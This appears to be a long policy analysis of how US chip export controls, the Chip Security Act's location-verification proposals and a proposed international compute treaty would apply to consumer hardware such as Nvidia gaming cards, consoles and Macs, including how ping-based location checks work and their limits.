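A PlayStation would be in the strictest category if Sony sold it as a server. Its TPP is half the level that would put a consumer chip in 3A090, but its chip is small, so its density is well above 5.92. All the other consumer products in the table with a TPP over 1,600 also exceed that density. Modern gaming chips are efficient, and the density limit restricts efficient data center chips.

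The TPP of Intel's laptop chip is about 10% below 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in the rule. If BIS dropped the marketing test and kept the rest of the rule, the next generation of ordinary laptop chips could fall under the licensing system.

TPP is a poor measure of what a Mac can do. The M3 Ultra version of Apple's Mac Studio, released in 2025 with up to 512 gigabytes of unified memory, can hold models more than ten times as large as an RTX 5090 can, yet its TPP is less than a fifth of the 4,800 limit. Its NPU could add up to about 580, depending on the number format behind Apple's figure of 36 TOPS, which would still leave the total under 1,600. The limit on consumer chips does not count memory, the feature that makes this machine attractive for running large models at home.

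The laptop version of the RTX 5090 falls outside 3A090, even though the desktop card of the same name is covered. The laptop version uses the smaller chip from the desktop RTX 5080, and its 1,824 AI TOPS convert to a TPP of 3,648.

### The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers

Most consumer products have had the same result under the US export thresholds since October 2023, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came close to changing where the RTX 5090 needs a license. Without exceptions, the worldwide license requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied even to an RTX 5090 shipped to a shop in Canada.

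The rule's exception for low processing performance let a single buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which is 1,700 H100s or about 4,000 RTX 5090s. Another exception covered buyers in a group of 18 places that included Canada, Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to countries outside the group. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the certificate had to go to BIS in advance only for shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. These limits would not have affected gamers, though large distributors might have had to track their shipments against them.

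BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule, but a year later Holland & Knight (2026) reported that no replacement had appeared. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The allowance for small buyers is still a useful precedent because it shows that a worldwide rule can spare consumers by counting the computing power each buyer receives instead of judging each product.

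### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS decides on licenses for China and Macau, but not which chips need one. Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, as does the RTX 5090, which has 32% of the TPP limit and 28% of the bandwidth limit.

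The conditions in the BIS rule suit bulk sales of data center chips much better than sales of gaming cards. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so any gaming card released later is excluded. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The customer must also describe its security measures and how it screens remote users. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year.

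The new policy also covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, and board makers such as Asus and MSI assemble most gaming cards in Asia. A distributor using the January policy for RTX 5090s would have to bring finished cards to the United States, have them tested and send them back across the Pacific. The consumer exception remains the simpler route. Oddly, an H200, which has more than twice the TPP of an RTX 5090, now has a better chance of a license than a gaming card shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan.

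### Does the November 2026 rule touch consumer hardware?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they could not buy. It requires a company to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the company knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

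The threshold for remote access is 12 million TPP, in one data center or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s, far more than any household has, though a business that rents out racks of gaming cards could come near it.

The remote-access rule counts only products in 3A090, 4A090 and their related entries, so its reach depends heavily on which gaming card is rented. A cloud company could rent 10,000 RTX 5080s to a Chinese customer, with a combined TPP of 36 million, without triggering the rule, although other end-use rules might still apply. With RTX 5090s, it would reach the threshold at 1,790 cards. The rule therefore has the same weakness as the list it depends on, because cards just under the line don't count, however large their combined TPP.

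The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. The RTX 5090 is in 3A090.a, so it needs a license unless an exception applies. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, but local consumers are not. The 2023 version of the consumer exception that needs no notice did not cover these five countries. Distributors in Southeast Asia and Brazil therefore need to check the amended list of exceptions before they ship the RTX 5090, but not before they ship the RTX 5080 or lower models.

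The third change may affect companies that design their own phone and laptop chips in China. Chip factories must presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is a data center product. This reverses the marketing test, since even a consumer chip is treated as a data center product until someone clears it. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The consumer product most likely to be affected is a phone processor designed by a Chinese company and made in a Taiwanese factory.

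### The Mast amendment

Congress has considered writing its own version of these lines into law. Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a draft dated June 27 by the Florida Republican Brian Mast, would require a license for any "covered integrated circuit" going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company based there. A chip is covered if it is already in 3A090 or if it meets any one of several technical limits:

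- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- bandwidth to other chips of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a combined bandwidth of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more

The RTX 5090 reaches three of the six limits even without counting its density. Its TPP is 6,704, and its memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second exceeds the combined limit on its own. It is the only consumer product in the table that reaches the bandwidth limit. The RTX 4090, RTX 5080, Radeon RX 9070 XT and PlayStation 5 Pro reach the limits on TPP and density.

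The draft then excludes any chip, or product containing one, that is "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This exclusion has no performance ceiling, so it would exempt even a gaming card with a TPP of 48,000, whereas the regulation lists any gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of marketing. The existing BIS rules would still apply to the RTX 5090, so a distributor would need an exception to send it to China, but none of the amendment's additional restrictions would affect it.

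The exclusion is important to gamers in China because the restrictions are severe. Besides covered chips, the draft defines "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every license. Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 is restricted if it meets the limits on TPP and density, the lowest of which is a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's mid-range RTX 5070 has a TPP of 1,976 and a density of about 7.5. If a later draft dropped the exclusion, that card's successor would face a complete ban in China.

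The amendment would also bar BIS from changing the technical limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and the draft sets no deadline for that strategy. It takes the formulas for TPP and density from 3A090 as it stood on January 1, 2026. A fixed definition gives companies certainty, but ordinary hardware would move closer to the limits every year while BIS could not adjust them.

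### Where the marketing test is hard to apply

Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS for a formal ruling if they are unsure. The classification is obvious for a phone or a server chip, but for some products in between it depends heavily on the words "designed or marketed."

Nvidia's L4, a small server card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4070, a gaming card from 2023. Their TPPs are about 1,940 and 1,860, and both have a performance density above 6. The L4 is in the strictest category and the gaming card is outside 3A090, a difference that the chips' physical properties do not explain.

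Workstation cards are harder to classify because buyers use them for professional work and sometimes put them in servers. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5000, with 48 gigabytes of memory, has a TPP of about 4,130 and a density of about 5.5. It falls outside paragraph .b only because it is a workstation product rather than a data center product. The more powerful RTX PRO 6000, with 96 gigabytes and a TPP of about 8,000, falls under paragraph .a in either case, but its eligibility for the consumer exception depends on the marketing test. Nvidia sells workstation and server editions of the RTX PRO 6000 with the same chip.

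If BIS applied the test to the chip design, the workstation edition would lose the exception because Nvidia markets that design for data centers. The RTX 5090 would lose it too, because it uses the same design with some circuits turned off. If BIS applied the test to the finished card, both cards would keep the exception. Testing the finished card fits the purpose of the exception better, but it would let a company change a chip's legal status by changing the card's cooler, case and marketing.

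Desktop AI computers are a newer problem. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of unified memory. Nvidia advertises one petaflop (1,000 trillion operations per second) in 4-bit operations with sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 2,000. 3A090 would cover a data center chip with that TPP unless its area exceeded 625 square millimeters, and the Spark's chip is much smaller. The Spark is not covered because it is a personal computer. Yet it shares a brand name and software with Nvidia's data center systems, has fast network ports for joining several units, and appeals mainly to people who develop models that will later run in data centers.

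The larger DGX Station puts a current data center chip, with a TPP of at least 40,000, into a desktop tower. The regulation handles this case well, because the chip is far above 4,800 and Nvidia clearly designed it for data centers. The Mast amendment is weak here, because its exclusion covers products "containing a covered integrated circuit" that are not for data centers, and a desktop tower arguably qualifies whatever chip it contains. Adding the regulation's ceiling of 4,800 to the exclusion would close this gap, but it would also end the RTX 5090's exemption.

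Apple's computers are an easier case for now. Hosting companies rent out Macs in racks, but Apple sells them as personal computers. If Apple joined two M5 Max chips, as it joined two M3 Max chips to make the M3 Ultra, the result would have a TPP of about 2,240, counting only the graphics processor, and memory bandwidth of about 1,230 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be high enough for the lower limits on data center chips, and its bandwidth would be 12% below the limit in the Mast amendment. Apple would then depend on the marketing test, as Nvidia does for its gaming cards.

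### Labels or numbers

The marketing test is easy to evade in principle, since it depends on the seller's intent rather than the buyer's use. Nvidia has tried to keep the gaming and data center markets apart for commercial reasons. At the end of 2017, it changed the license for its GeForce gaming drivers to forbid most use in data centers, which pushed companies toward its more expensive cards. The license is useful evidence of how Nvidia markets a card, but it does little to stop a buyer in another country who ignores it.

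A laboratory can measure a chip against a purely technical threshold, as the January 2026 rule requires for H200s, and the result does not depend on how the chip is advertised. But chip designers can build to just under a published limit. Nvidia's H20, a data center chip for China, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It also read memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed usually limits inference, so the H20 was strong at running trained models despite its low TPP and density. The government responded in April 2025 by requiring licenses for the H20 because of its bandwidth.

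The bandwidth threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second soon affected a gaming card too. The RTX 5090D V2, which went on sale in China in August 2025, reads memory at 1,344 gigabytes per second, 4% below the threshold. Nvidia also cut the card's memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes. A technical threshold therefore gives customers a worse product even when makers design around it, but it cannot keep them from getting one almost as good as the threshold allows.

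A rule based only on technical limits would also affect far more people. Applying the data center limits to every chip would put six of the nine products in the table into the strictest category, along with the RTX 5070. Raising the density limits enough to exempt gaming cards would also exempt the data center chips that use the same designs. No combination of TPP and density limits can separate an L4 from an RTX 4070, because the two chips are nearly identical on those measures.

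Bandwidth between chips separates data center chips from gaming cards much better. The H100's links are about seven times as fast as a gaming card's connection. Gamers gain nothing from faster links, so limiting link speed would not make any consumer product worse. But the limit would do little to restrict inference on single cards, which doesn't need fast links, and Nvidia could sell data center chips with slow links that were still very good at inference.

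The current combination of a marketing test and a hard TPP ceiling therefore seems better than either part alone. The marketing test spares ordinary products whose specifications resemble those of data center chips, and the ceiling limits how powerful a chip can be exported under a false label. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also advise keeping the marketing test for now. The main weakness is that BIS has left the ceiling at 4,800 since 2023 while consumer hardware has kept improving.

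### When mid-range cards would reach 4,800

In recent generations, the last two digits of an Nvidia gaming card's number have shown its class, or place in the range: 90 for the top card, 80 for the next, 70 for the upper middle and 60 for the cheaper cards that many gamers buy. Comparing cards of the same class across generations gives a rough growth rate. The table projects two such rates forward, one measured from 2020–21 to 2025 and one from the latest generation alone.

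| Class | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2025 | Increase needed to reach 4,800 | Year reached at the longer trend | Year reached at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,904 | 3,118 | 3,602 | 33% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 70 | 1,301 | 1,864 | 1,976 | 143% | 2034 | about 2054 |
| 60 | 815 | 968 | 1,228 | 291% | 2039 | 2036 |

The RTX 5080's successor would need to be a third faster than the RTX 5080 to cross the export threshold. The RTX 4080 was 64% faster than the RTX 3080, but the RTX 5080 was only 16% faster than the RTX 4080. The 80 class could therefore cross in the next generation or the one after. These cards are expensive but popular with enthusiasts, so the number of people who own a controlled card would then grow considerably.

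True mid-range cards would take much longer to reach the threshold. At the average pace since 2020, the 70 class would cross it in 2034 and the 60 class toward the end of the 2030s. The 70 class gained only 6% between 2023 and 2025, and at that pace it would not cross until the 2050s. That date is useless as a forecast, but it does show that the class is not moving steadily toward the threshold.

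A change in number formats could bring these dates forward suddenly. Today's gaming cards do twice as many operations each time the bit length halves, so every format gives the same TPP. Nvidia's GB300 data center chip does three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8, which raises its TPP by half. If Nvidia gave its gaming cards the same feature, a card as fast as the RTX 5080 at 8 bits would have a TPP of about 5,400 and cross the threshold immediately. The 70 class would cross around 2030. These cards would run some compressed models faster, but they would be no better at most of the work that worries BIS.

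The memory-bandwidth limit in the Mast amendment would take somewhat longer to affect cards below the top one. Bandwidth in the 80 class rose from 760 to 960 gigabytes per second between 2020 and 2025, or about 5.5% a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit of 1,400 in about 2032.

Nvidia can also choose to stay under the threshold. It kept the RTX 4090 D 2% below the limit for the Chinese market, and it could do the same with a future 80-class card. Gamers elsewhere would probably still get the faster version, since exports to most rich countries need no license. An unchanged threshold would then mainly affect buyers in China and in the other places where the top card already needs a license or an exception. If BIS wanted to avoid that, it could raise the consumer ceiling every few years without changing the limits for data center chips.

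## Reading the chip-tracking bills: which products would have to report their location

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress for tracking exported AI chips, covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards when it was introduced in May 2025. By June 2026 its sponsor was offering a version that left them out. In between, lawmakers had added a test based on whether a chip is marketed for data centers. Export control category 3A090 has a similar test, but it also has a ceiling of 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP) that brings the top gaming cards under export controls, and the bill left that ceiling out. No version covered phones, laptops or consoles, because none of them is in 3A090.

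### The 2025 bill and its first rewrite

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House. The bill defined a "covered integrated circuit product" purely by export category, regardless of how the maker advertised it. It listed 3A090, 4A090, two related numbers ending in ".z" (which marks products from other categories that also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits) and any successor categories. The definition therefore covered the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5080.

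Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have had to make sure that every covered product carried "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exported it, shipped it between foreign countries or transferred it within a foreign country. The bill had no exemption for older products or private sellers. On a literal reading, a gamer in Lyon who sold a used RTX 4090 to a neighbor after the deadline would have broken the rule. Commerce would probably have written an exemption, but the bill did not require it to.

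Huizenga's bill also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each exported product. Within a year, the department had to study further measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Such modification could mean slowing a chip down or switching it off remotely. The study would have included gaming cards above the threshold, which gaming sites noticed.

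A replacement text dated July 15, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute"), followed within about two months. It kept the export categories but added that the Secretary of Commerce "is authorized to modify" the definition so that it covered only products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". The Secretary could therefore have dropped the RTX 5090 from the list at any time, but did not have to. A separate clause specified that the Act did not direct the Secretary to require checks on products marketed for other uses, but it did not forbid such checks.

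The July draft also doubled the deadline to about a year and listed acceptable mechanisms for the first time. Exporters now had to ensure only that a mechanism "secured" a product, not that the product was "outfitted with" one, so an auditor's visit could satisfy a requirement that had previously implied something inside the product. The draft also included a statement that it did not require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

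### The June 2026 wording

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. In the passage Rehman quotes, the aim had changed from knowing where a product is to verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". The June text defines that term as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

On June 28, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It is separate from the previous day's Mast amendment, which concerns licenses rather than tracking. Huizenga's amendment limits the scope in two main places. In the definitions, the Secretary "shall routinely modify" the list of covered products "to ensure only" those "designed or marketed for datacenter use" are subject to the requirements. The July draft had left this to the Secretary's discretion.

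The second limit is a list of things that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" do. Four of them matter for consumers:

- require mechanisms on exports of products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use"
- require a mechanism that may hinder a product's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism"
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware
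- apply any of the requirements to covered products in the United States

A third exclusion covers chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", but it has a drafting error. It narrows the term "covered integrated circuit", while the tracking requirement applies to a "covered integrated circuit product", which the amendment defines separately. An agency or court would probably treat the two terms as the same, and the other limits protect gaming cards anyway, but the error is still worth fixing before the text becomes law.

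| Product, if sold abroad | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia L4 (small server card) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia DGX Station (desktop with a data center chip) | Covered | Depends on its marketing and the Secretary | Arguable |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | Covered | Up to the Secretary | Not covered, if BIS judges the finished card |
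| RTX 5080, PlayStation 5 Pro, iPhone | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The condition in the fourth row comes from the word "designed", which the July draft did not use. The word could be read to bring in the RTX 5090, because that card shares a chip design with server cards. That reading would defeat the obvious purpose of the exclusion, and I doubt BIS would adopt it.

A more realistic gap is that the exclusion depends on the product, not on who owns it. Nvidia's A100, a data center GPU from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, and hobbyists and small laboratories buy used ones. A hobbyist in Berlin who sells a single A100 to another is transferring a covered product. The amendment has no minimum quantity, unlike the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers.

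The list of things the amendment does not direct also includes limiting Commerce's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS writes its export rules. Congress would not be ordering BIS to require a location check for RTX 5090s, but BIS could still try to make one a condition of exporting them to China, much as it now requires laboratory tests for H200s.

The exemption for chips in the United States has a much larger effect on what the bill can track. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that only about 18% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. In those countries, Commerce could enforce a tracking rule with the owner's cooperation. Much of the smuggling risk lies there, so the narrow scope makes sense, but the bill would fall far short of tracking all the world's AI chips.

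### Where the bill stands in December 2026

By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The chip provisions had moved through the Senate separately. In July, the Chinese embassy protested after reports that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

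Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last important holdout, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on Bloomberg, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that negotiators could release the final defense bill within days.

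That final text was not public on December 4, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its final scope was unknown. Faisal describes the tracking provision as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. This matches the choice of mechanisms in the June amendment but does not show whether the exclusion for gaming cards survived. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bills, described their aim more broadly than the June amendment does, saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that would cover an RTX 5090 and even the processor in a washing machine, so I would not read the remark as a description of the scope.

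The politics favor passage. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%. His estimate is not specific to the tracking bill, and he made it before people had absorbed the reports of Scott's approval.

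If Congress enacted the June wording at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by about the end of July 2027, then issue draft rules by late September and a final rule by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that these periods are far too long. The growth figures for data centers support the objection, because a stock of computing power growing 2.5 times a year would more than double before the first requirement took effect.

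### Audits, attestations and pings

The June amendment lets Commerce choose among four kinds of mechanism, and it can choose differently for different regions and companies.

The simplest method is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. An inspector compares serial numbers with the sales records and looks for missing machines. This needs no new technology, but the inspector learns only where the chips were that day. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so an operator could rent out or remove machines between visits and bring them back in time. Commerce could fix this by writing unannounced visits into its rules.

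An attestation is a formal statement that all the chips are accounted for. It can come only from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or an organization that the Secretary considers reliable. Huizenga's amendment also requires the American companies to keep continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The option suits Microsoft or Google, which run their own data centers abroad. A Malaysian cloud company would have to accept audits or pings unless the Secretary approved it to make attestations.

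The third option is pings, and the fourth is any other method or combination of methods that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a product has not gone to a forbidden country.

Under the first two options, the chip itself does nothing. Only the ping makes a product report its location in the way that worries gamers, and Commerce could satisfy the June wording without requiring any pings.

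### How a ping locates a chip

A ping-based check uses a landmark server, a computer that the government or chipmaker trusts, at a known location. In a well-designed check, the server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker stored inside it, then sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old reply. The server measures how long the exchange took.

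Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometers, half of it on the way out. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Indirect cable routes, busy routers and the chip's own processing time all add delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds may well come from a machine only 300 kilometers away.

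The speed of light in fiber slightly understates how far away a chip could be, because a smuggler could use a radio or satellite link. Those links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, 300,000 kilometers a second. At that speed, a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of up to 1,500 kilometers, so a cautious rule would use that limit.

How small the circle must be depends on how far the chip is from China. For a data center in Singapore, 1,500 kilometers is small enough, because Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. To show that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, the server needs a reply in less than a millisecond, so the server would have to be in or near the city with a very direct connection. Commerce therefore could not use one time limit for every country.

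If a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen and leaves behind a computer to relay messages, the server's request still has to travel about 2,600 kilometers to Shenzhen and the reply has to come back. The round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds in fiber, so the relay cannot meet a 10-millisecond limit. A smuggler who stole the chip's key could meet the limit, because any computer in Singapore could then sign the reply. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key, and the June amendment does not allow Congress's mandate to require new hardware to protect it.

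The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that far and back through fiber. Checks with that accuracy can tell one country from another in most places, but they cannot show which building a chip is in.

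### What Nvidia has built, and what the industry says

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Eight months later, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

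Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He supports the bill, he was describing conversations, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, but its own product is consistent with it.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers (*Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports. The software estimates location from server data and communication delay, and it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

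On November 30, 2026, Nvidia moved to require one group of customers to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date, Voltgrid News notes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a similar condition, under which cloud companies must join a monitoring program to become official partners.

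Location checks have therefore been tested in cooperative data centers, but only on a small scale. The 100,000 chips are about 1.4% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The customers in the program also have a reason to follow the rules, since Nvidia decides who gets its next chips. A reseller who plans to ship servers to Shenzhen will not install the software. Success with willing customers shows that the measurement works, but gives little evidence of how many smuggled chips a mandate would find.

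Nvidia also objects on security grounds. In August 2025, responding to proposals for kill switches in exported chips, it argued that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because attackers would find and use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The argument is strong against a remote off switch, since a hacker who gained control of it could shut down computers in hospitals and banks. It is weaker against a location check, which only responds to a query, though any code that responds to outside messages is a possible target for attackers. The June amendment requires Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, but the study is not due until after the first requirements take effect.

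### The same check on a gaming PC

If Congress dropped the exclusion and required pings from every RTX 5090 sold abroad, a single server could handle the traffic, since a million cards replying once a week would send fewer than two replies a second. Nearly everything else about tracking them would be harder than in a data center.

Location checks based on signal travel time would be less accurate for home devices, because a home internet connection often adds 10 to 20 milliseconds before a signal reaches the long-distance network. For a PC in Munich and a landmark server in Frankfurt, about 300 kilometers away, the round trip by fiber takes at least 3 milliseconds, and the home connection might add 20. A 23-millisecond reply would show only that the PC is within 2,300 kilometers of Frankfurt, a circle that includes Moscow. Moving the server to Munich would save only 3 milliseconds. A data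 center operator can solve the problem with a better line to a nearby server, but a gamer has to use whatever connection the local internet company provides.

Nvidia could fall back on the PC's internet address, which usually reveals the country. But many gamers use a virtual private network for ordinary reasons, and it hides the PC's real address by routing traffic through another place.

Missing responses are a bigger problem than bad timing. Under the June amendment, the final rule may require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a product is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip in a data center stops responding rarely enough that each case is worth investigating, but a graphics card in a gaming PC stops responding when its owner goes on vacation, replaces it or moves to an apartment without internet.

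As a rough example, suppose there are a million covered gaming cards abroad. If 1% are kept offline in a forbidden country and 5% of the rest happen not to report their location for a month, the missing reports would trigger alerts for 10,000 diverted cards and 49,500 others. About five of every six alerts would be false. At one hour per case, clearing that month's alerts would take about 30 people a full year.

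Resale would also make the register inaccurate. Data center chips usually change hands with invoices and contracts, but gamers sell old cards online for cash. If 15% of cards were resold each year and nobody reported the sales, nearly 40% of the entries would list the wrong owner after three years. Requiring private sellers to report sales would add paperwork like that for a used car, but graphics cards have no license plates to help police enforce the rule.

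The check would also lack a penalty. Nvidia could put the ping in its driver, the software that lets a PC use the card, but an owner could keep an old driver or, on Linux, use one that volunteers wrote. To force participation, the card would have to slow down or stop when it missed a check, and the June amendment disclaims that kind of mechanism. If a gaming card worked normally without reporting, its owner would have no reason to keep reporting, so the cards that did would mostly belong to people who had nothing to hide or had never looked at the settings.

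Small buyers would fare worst under the other options. A $5,000 audit visit would add about 1.5% to the price of eight B300 chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 each, but would cost two and a half times the launch price of an RTX 5090. Attestation would not help a student in Brazil, who is not an American company and whom the Secretary is unlikely to recognize as a reliable organization. A hobbyist with a used A100 would still face an audit cost that is high relative to the chip's price, because the June exclusion does not protect them.

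The location record holds business information when the chip's owner is a cloud company, but for a gamer it would be a file on a private person: a name, a card's permanent identity, an approximate home location and, if Commerce kept the logs, the times when the PC was online. Huizenga's amendment applies export law's existing confidentiality provisions to the record but sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep it. It also directs the department to explain how the rules would work in countries with privacy laws. That is manageable for data about servers in Frankfurt, but European regulators would treat the same data about gamers at home as personal information, and Nvidia could have to break either American or European law.

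To find gaming cards that smugglers buy in bulk, the government could learn more from distributors than from location reports. An order for 500 RTX 5090s appears on one invoice, and the government could ask about it without involving other buyers. The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each buyer also separated large purchases from small ones.

The next proposal may be stricter. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a system verifying the license before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. This would work even if the owner refused to cooperate, because a chip without permission could not function. It would also be much closer to the kill switch that the June amendment avoids. How the new bill defines "advanced" would matter far more to gamers than anything in the current one,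 because a card it covered might need permission to run games, which a ping rule would not require.

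## Converting proposed treaty limits into consumer hardware

Export controls and the tracking bills apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A treaty on AI computing could also limit what people own and run in their own countries. One detailed proposal would put any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s under international monitoring. A gamer would have to own 38 RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, to exceed that limit. Hardly any household has that many, but a large gaming café might, and a college dormitory might too if the limit is read literally. Another proposal, Plan A, would exempt consumer devices unless their production was on track to double.

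### The 16-H100 limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects such AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.

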